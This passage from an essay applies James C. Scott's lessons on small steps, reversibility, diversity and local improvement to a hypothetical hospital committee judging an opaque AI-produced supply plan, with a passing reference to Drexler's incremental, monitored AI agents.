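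Small steps limit the damage a flaw can do. The committee could try an opaque plan in three hospitals before deciding about the other 37, much as Drexler would have AI agents act in increments while other systems monitor the results. But some harms appear only at full scale. If all forty hospitals switch to one cheap supplier, its rivals may close, and a trial in three hospitals would not reveal this because the rivals would survive it. Other harms take too long to appear, as they did in the forests.

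Changes that planners can undo are safer for the same reason, and Scott quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold's advice to "keep all the parts" when tinkering. For the hospitals, this means keeping contracts with old suppliers and paying pharmacists to practise ordering by hand. Both cost money every year, and skills fade even with paid practice. A series of small changes can also be impossible to reverse, even if each one was easy to undo. The committee could save effort by demanding full understanding only for large or irreversible steps, but somebody would have to judge which steps are irreversible, and that may require a good understanding of the plan.

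Allowing for surprises can be simple. Scott praises a leaflet from Yale's health clinic that advised people to eat as varied a diet as possible, because researchers had recently discovered many essential nutrients and would presumably discover more. Anyone can follow that advice, and it protects them against deficiencies that nobody has identified yet. A committee could similarly require two suppliers in different countries for every essential medicine. But variety helps only with some surprises. Two suppliers may buy the same ingredient from the same factory, and a budget can't cover a spare for everything.

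The fourth rule is different because people can't easily improve a plan they don't understand. Scott mentions teams in Meiji Japan who studied farmers' own innovations, then took them to the laboratory to perfect them. An AI system could learn from pharmacists similarly if it published a plan they could read and let them depart from it. Their improvements would also make the plan longer and more specific to each place. After five years, the page the committee approved might describe the hospitals poorly, and the committee would have to decide whether to make the hospitals match it again.
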